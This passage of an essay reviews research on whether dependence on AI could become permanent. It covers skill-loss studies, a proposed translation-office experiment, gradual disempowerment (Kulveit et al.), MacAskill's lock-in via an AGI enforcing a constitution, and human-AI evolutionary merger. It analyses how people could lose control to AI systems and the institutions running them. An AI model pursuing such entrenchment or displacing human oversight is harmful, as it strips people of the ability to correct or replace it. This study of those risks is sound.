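There is even less evidence on how price affects AI use. In the puzzle experiment, people made half as many requests when each cost 80% more, although the difference was statistically weak. Those people were new to the task and had no habit of using AI for it. A test of lock-in would have to raise the price for people who had relied on AI for months.

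### Why rising use can't settle the question

Contractor and Reyes cite an OpenAI figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. In the Chinese county, the share of students who used generative AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues also cite a survey in which 84% of American upper-secondary students said they had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025.

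The Chinese students illustrate why such figures can't show whether people use AI because it is good or because it has created a need for itself. Their use of AI accelerated in September 2024 and January 2025, when DeepSeek released new models, which suggests that they took it up because it had improved. But homework done with AI also got better marks. If teachers responded by setting harder assignments, students who worked without it would have fallen behind and had a reason to start using AI even if it had stayed the same.

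Either process would produce the same rising curve, and both could happen at once. To tell them apart, researchers would need a comparison with an unchanged environment, as with the accountants. Here, that means classes in which homework had not become harder.

### What remains to be measured

The models need several quantities that these studies don't supply.

| Quantity | Evidence so far | What is missing |
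|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Surveys and usage records | How much of each task people hand over |
| Speed of forgetting | Half the loss in about 48 days for unused cognitive skills | The rate for people who use AI every day |
| Speed of relearning | No clear lasting loss among 13 endoscopists | How fast people recover after a definite loss |
| Skill left after long AI use | Exam scores about 20% lower among Chinese students | Tests of working adults after years of use |
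| Effect of low skill on reliance | People who asked for answers had scored about the same beforehand as people who asked for hints | An experiment that changes skill and then records reliance |
| Effect of changed surroundings on AI's advantage | No direct measurement | A comparison of changed and unchanged workplaces |
| How often people reconsider using AI | No direct measurement | Records of people who switch in both directions |
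| Cost of crowding | AI output is more alike than people's | How much income similar work loses |

The most important missing measurements are probably how fast people relearn and how often they reconsider. These two rates determine the timescale ratio, ρ, so without them nobody can say whether a real profession could be trapped in the way Frigerio and colleagues describe.

Whether low skill makes people rely more on AI also needs a better test, because the reinforcing loop within a single user depends on it. Three easy fraction problems measure skill only roughly. Krakauer cites experiments in which people who had used an aid for one task were more likely to use an aid for the next, but habit could explain that without any loss of skill.

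### A study that could detect hysteresis

In Krakauer's proposed experiment, skill might return at a lower level of AI availability than the level at which it collapsed simply because people take time to relearn. Having people reach the same price from above and below would avoid this problem.

Suppose a translation company has sixty offices. It randomly chooses thirty to have free AI for eight months, while translators in the other thirty pay $2 a page for it. After that, everyone pays $1 a page. If the earlier prices have no lasting effect, the two groups' use of AI will gradually converge. If a year later the first group still uses AI for 70% of its pages and the second for 20%, and neither figure is changing, then AI use has two stable levels at the same price.

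Eight months is five times Krakauer's estimate of 48 days, long enough for about 97% of the eventual loss of skill. If relearning is slower than forgetting, the period at $1 would have to be longer. The company should assign whole offices to a price, because translators copy their colleagues. Sixty offices would then provide only sixty observations, however many people worked in them. The company would also have to use the same version of the AI throughout and record any use of other chatbots. Otherwise, it could mistake the effect of a better product or of secretly using another chatbot for an effect of history.

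Every few months, some of the translators would translate an unfamiliar text without AI, with a bonus for quality to motivate them. Others in the same office would take only the last test, because each test is also practice.

It would be easier to start with existing records. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) relates several years of online practice, when AI was available, to performance on tests that prohibit it. Such records could show whether people's skill recovers after they stop using AI. But people who choose to stop may be those who find it easiest, so studying these records can't replace random assignment.

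The unaided tests would also help explain any remaining difference between the offices. If translators who'd had free AI still translated badly without it, lost skill would be the likely reason they kept using it. If they translated as well as the others but still gave AI most of their pages, the reason might be that clients had come to expect faster work. The company could then offer retraining in some of these offices and longer deadlines in others, and see which went back to working without AI.

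## Whether dependence on AI could become permanent

If a translation company's staff can no longer work without AI and the AI fails, the company may close, but its clients can go to a competitor, an option that a whole society doesn't have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a permanent loss as one in which people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and also lose, for good, every realistic means of regaining it. They might still be numerous and prosperous, and still vote. But if they could restore their influence by winning an election or closing a data centre, the loss would not be permanent.

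### From one task to a whole society

When one profession depends on AI, the rest of society can still help it. If accountants forget how to work without AI, a parliament can fund their retraining and universities can provide it. That help would fail only if politics and education had come to depend on AI too, with each kind of dependence making the others worse.

For dependence to become permanent, alternatives to AI would also have to disappear. A law firm that stops training junior lawyers can hire from firms that still train them, but if every firm stops, there will eventually be nobody to hire. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that a practice that looks efficient in one firm can make a society fragile when everyone adopts it.

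*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's resilience to the variety of its countries and institutions. This variety protects humanity as long as they don't all fail together. Suppose each of ten countries has a 20% chance of losing the ability to run its hospitals without AI. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten lose that ability is about one in ten million. If all ten buy the same system and close the same training programmes, the chance could be as high as 20%.

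Even then, someone with the authority and the will might reverse course, as Sweden's government did when it moved traffic to the right. With AI, the company that could withdraw a system may be profiting from it, while the people who want it withdrawn may have no say in the decision. Humanity also has no central authority, so it could lose control through many small decisions to delegate to AI, each sensible for whoever made it.

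In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes how delegating decisions to AI could lead to more delegation. Institutions come to regard human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the capacity to deliberate, can no longer contest AI's decisions, and can't undo the change.

The last steps of the argument are the least convincing. People can often challenge work they couldn't do themselves, as a patient does by asking for a different surgeon. Under most of the models' escape conditions, people can also regain a lost skill by practising again. Permanent dependence therefore requires people to lose power as well as skill.

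### Why institutions might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, explains how people could lose that power without any AI system trying to take it. The paper starts by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well. People partly ensure this on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but it also happens because these systems can't function without people. A factory owner needs workers who are fit enough to come back the next day, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders.

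AI could weaken both kinds of influence by offering a cheaper or better replacement for people in almost every role. Managers, ministers and artists would be under pressure to use it, and rivals would eventually displace those who refused. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies would lose less by neglecting its citizens' health or education. In a podcast interview, co-author David Duvenaud called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

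Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another, making it harder to rely on one system to make up for a loss in another. This is why "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the result could be effectively irreversible. For example, if people lose their jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state just when it needed them less. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax and persuading the public that it was harmful. If they succeeded, they would have more to spend on the next campaign.

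There is some evidence for a feedback loop in culture. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from the users again, which entrenches existing beliefs. In data on real GPT use, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but the drop may also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or changed what people used them for. Less varied conversations are also a much smaller change than a loss of political influence.

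*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, describes how the effects of single conversations could spread through the economy and culture. If teams of people and AI work faster than people alone, but produce work that reflects the people's values less faithfully, they could still win most of the market. More of the economy and culture would then reflect values that nobody in particular holds.

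The claim about the state's incentives is harder to test. Oil is a partial comparison, because it can also fund a government without much money from taxpayers. Several oil-rich states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. Unlike oil, though, AI might also replace police officers and civil servants, who can refuse orders.

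### Power that someone wants to keep

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the outcome could occur without anyone wanting it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill is more concerned with people who gain power and use AI to keep it. He is answering the objection that, unless humanity goes extinct, the effects of today's actions will eventually "wash out".

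MacAskill calls an effect persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's remaining time, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who consider a feature of the world locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. This differs from defining lock-in as a state that outlasts its original reason, because a ruler can lock in a constitution by their definition while he still has his reason for imposing it.

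Dependence on AI could become permanent through an institution run by AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of military and police robots, and store copies in several places. If later versions drifted from their instructions, the government could reload the original and compare them with it. MacAskill likens this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution meant.

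Other mechanisms would remove the usual causes of change. Death might no longer remove rulers, since digital minds need not die and biological ageing may become treatable. Children often reject their parents' values, but people could choose the values of the AI systems they build. Inventions might run out, so new ones would no longer upset established powers. Outsiders could no longer interfere if one country dominated the world, or if defence became much easier than attack.

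Nobody would need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can stay in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Some invented numbers show what it requires.

| Risk of losing power | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% a year, for ever | The government lasts about a century on average |
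| 10% in each period, while the periods double in length | A 35% chance of lasting about 10,000 years |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each later one | An 81% chance of never losing power |

So even if each period in power is longer than the last, the government will eventually fall unless the risk per period keeps shrinking.

MacAskill cites historical purges as evidence that people would try to make their values permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Such cases show that rulers often want permanence, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can achieve it, since the regimes of Hitler and Pol Pot, also on his list, were short-lived. MacAskill replies that past rulers lacked the technology, and that history could be like a roulette ball, which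 looks unpredictable until it settles.

He expects the range of possible futures, measured by the variance in their value, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is a personal judgement, and others who take the idea seriously are less sure of it. *Weak point in most important century lock in* critiques its writer's own series on why this century may matter more than any other, listing lock-in among the series' weakest points and calling the main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

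### The claim that AI lock-in has begun

Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that AI lock-in is already emerging for individuals, societies and nations. They use the term for excessive reliance on AI that erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, and leaves them vulnerable when AI is unavailable or compromised. For example, a country whose hospitals all used one foreign model could lose access to it overnight in a trade dispute. Kim, Lee and colleagues want researchers and governments to prepare at all three levels before such dependence becomes entrenched.

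Their argument relies on detailed scenarios. These can show how a failure might spread from one person's lost skill to a national crisis, but not how likely that is. The studies of students and endoscopists give some support to the claim about skills, but none shows people continuing to use AI after it stopped benefiting them.

A sudden outage might make permanent dependence on AI less likely, because people would see how dependent they were, which they might not notice if the system never failed. If a country's hospitals lost their AI for a month, the harm could be severe without being permanent, and voters and doctors might then demand a second supplier or regular practice without AI.

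### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

The aphid and Buchnera now survive only together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could take humans and AI further and make them a single unit of evolution. Separate organisms have merged before. The complex cells of animals and plants arose when one microbe came to live inside another, and the inner microbe's descendants are now mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

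Humans and AI systems could depend on each other without becoming a single evolutionary individual. Natural selection can act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs differ, some leave more successors than others, and the successors resemble the pairs they came from. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that a social rule could bring this about. Children already resemble their parents genetically. If society also required everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device received a copy of the parents' algorithms, pairs would resemble their parent pairs too.

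Rainey supports this with a bacterial experiment in which a rule imposed from outside had a similar effect. Researchers grew red and green strains together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they discarded the half of the communities furthest from an equal mixture and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the mixtures had survived. When the researchers chose communities at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

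Rainey expects that selection on human-AI pairs would likewise align the partners' interests and make them more dependent on each other, until they no longer needed the rule. But 35 human generations would take about nine centuries, and a society could repeal the rule at any time before then.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey says that current language models don't reproduce in this sense, because companies retrain and update them. The models can therefore change the conditions under which people evolve, as language and tools have, without forming part of a new individual. He sees two ways AI could become part of one. AI systems could reproduce and evolve by themselves and then enter partnerships with people, or families could pass AI systems down as part of raising children.

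Researchers could look for evidence of the second by checking whether children's AI systems resemble their parents' more than those of unrelated people, and whether the differences affect how many children people have. At present, a child is likely to use the same few commercial models as everyone else, and companies replace those models many times in a generation. Parents do pass on devices, subscriptions and settings, but this is closer to passing on property than to heredity.

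Businesses might change faster. Rainey suggests that a company could store its routines, knowledge and training in an AI system and copy that system into new companies, which would then recruit their own staff. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and people would keep their jobs by following the AI's routines. Restaurant chains already do something similar with handbooks, so researchers would have to show that the AI copies carried over more of the parent company than a handbook does, and that this affected which companies spread.

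If such a merger happened, people might not control it. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls them. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy. But that history may not reassure people, who, unlike mitochondria, care about their autonomy.

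The merged unit also wouldn't have to think as a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats what further organisation would turn an evolutionary individual into a cognitive one as a separate question.

### The comparison with electricity and writing

Modern societies can't do without electricity or writing. A city without power for a month would struggle to pump water and keep food cold. Yet parliaments still regulate electricity companies, and literate people still decide what to write. These examples are a strong objection to any argument that we have lost control of a technology simply because we can't stop using it.

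Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that AI could replace more kinds of work than electric motors did. Motors replaced muscle power, but factories still needed people to run them, so workers could strike and kept their bargaining power. A technology that does almost any job, including management and government, might leave workers with no bargaining power.

Relying on AI could also weaken officials' ability to regulate it. An electricity inspector can decide whether a power company's prices are fair without the company's help. But an official who asks an AI system to assess a report it wrote may miss an error that the system repeats in its assessment. If officials also let the system choose their goals, as in Krakauer's example of the man planning his retirement, they may no longer notice when they should overrule it.

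These replies hold only if AI takes over almost all work, or at least the work that gives people influence. If AI remains better than people at some tasks and worse at others, the comparison with electricity is a good one. An accountant who can't work without AI but can still vote, change jobs and sue the supplier depends on AI roughly as a baker depends on an electric oven.

### Competition, regulation and handing over control

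Competition and regulation can also restore lost choices. Customers can leave an AI supplier that treats them badly, and legislators can require companies to keep people in charge of important decisions. The mechanisms for permanent control that MacAskill describes work best where competition has ended.

Kulveit and his co-authors, however, argue that competition pushes people out. A company can choose between AI suppliers, but it may lose out to competitors if it uses none. How quickly this happens depends on the size of AI's advantage. Suppose that firms run by people grow by 3% a year and firms run by AI grow by 5%. If they start at the same size, the AI-run firms will be twice as large after about 36 years, so a parliament would have several election cycles in which to act. If the AI-run firms grow by 20% a year instead, they will be twice as large after about four and a half years.

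A rule that applies to every firm in a country removes this competitive pressure domestically, but firms abroad may still have an advantage. Countries would then need a treaty or trade restrictions.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend, might give people more effective control by handling difficult problems better. Refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake. Davidson also suggests that people could respond to problems as they emerge, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

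Duvenaud answers that competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. An aligned assistant might tell a company director that replacing the staff would harm society, and the director might do it anyway because a rival was about to. But directors and ministers with good advice would be better able to foresee the outcome and agree on rules to prevent it. Davidson's point about handing over control is strongest where people can take control back if the AI turns out worse than expected.

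### Resistance that gradual scenarios may leave out

People who are losing their jobs and influence may fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes risks worse but omit the feedback that would slow them. He objects that the account by Kulveit and his co-authors and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both treat society as largely passive.

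Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than earlier revolts, because many of the workers AI affects are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

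Countries are also likely to differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and more protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. For people to lose influence worldwide, they would have to lose it under all of these systems. If one country kept people in charge of its schools and courts, others could see the results and copy it.

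Jedlička adds that fear of advanced AI could change events before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", an abrupt social change that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. A forecast of disempowerment might also prove wrong because it persuades people to prevent disempowerment. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, researchers say the time to prepare is now.

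The main difficulty is that resistance needs leverage. A strike works because an employer loses money without its workers, and a revolt may succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. If AI could replace both workers and soldiers, people would lose these forms of resistance when they most wanted to use them. Jedlička's examples are therefore most reassuring about the years before AI can do this. Even the Luddites, whose jobs machines had not yet taken over, had only a short-lived effect.

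Conflict could also make matters worse. Jedlička expects that people whose income depends on AI may form a political bloc to defend it, and he accepts that a government that suppresses an uprising may come out stronger. He also warns against survivorship bias. The societies still here to study are those that escaped earlier technological traps, so their success doesn't guarantee that people would keep control of AI smarter than they are. His critique makes smooth disempowerment less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would win a conflict.

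### Telling harmful dependence from harmless dependence

To judge whether dependence on a system is harmful, it is more useful to ask who controls it, whether people could survive its failure and what else they could use than whether they could stop using it. People could not easily stop using electricity or writing, but that alone does not make their dependence on them harmful.

People control a system they depend on if they can change how it works or replace whoever runs it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that a few firms increasingly control access to AI, and that their incentives may not match what society needs. Voters can use laws to regulate a supplier in their own country, but they have less power over one abroad.

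A society can survive the failure of something it depends on if it has a stopgap that lasts until the repair is done. A hospital with four days of fuel for its generators can get through a power cut of a few hours. If its AI failed and its staff needed three months to relearn how to plan treatment without it, the hospital would need a stopgap for that long, such as a second AI system or doctors from elsewhere. Park and colleagues doubt that policy alone could restore a capability that has been fully delegated to AI. But in their equations practice rebuilds skill, so paying people to practise could work if the society could manage in the meantime.

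An alternative has to be usable in practice. A rival AI model protects a bank from a bad supplier, but not from a fault that affects all such models. A paper form is of little use if the office that processed it has closed.

| Dependence | Who controls it | What happens if it fails | What else people could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | No single owner | It can't fail everywhere at once | Speech, for many purposes |
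| Electricity | Companies under public regulation | Generators cover short cuts, but long ones are dangerous | Other power stations or solar panels |
| A bank's payment code, maintained by an AI model on its own computers | The bank | Payments may stop until someone repairs the code | Another model, or programmers who know the code |
| All of a country's welfare decisions, made by one foreign company's AI | A company that voters can't replace | People go without money until officials rebuild the service | Nothing, if the old offices have closed |

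The last example is harmful on every count, though a government could make it safer by keeping some offices open to decide a share of cases without AI. This would be cheapest before the experienced staff had left, which is also when the offices would seem least necessary.
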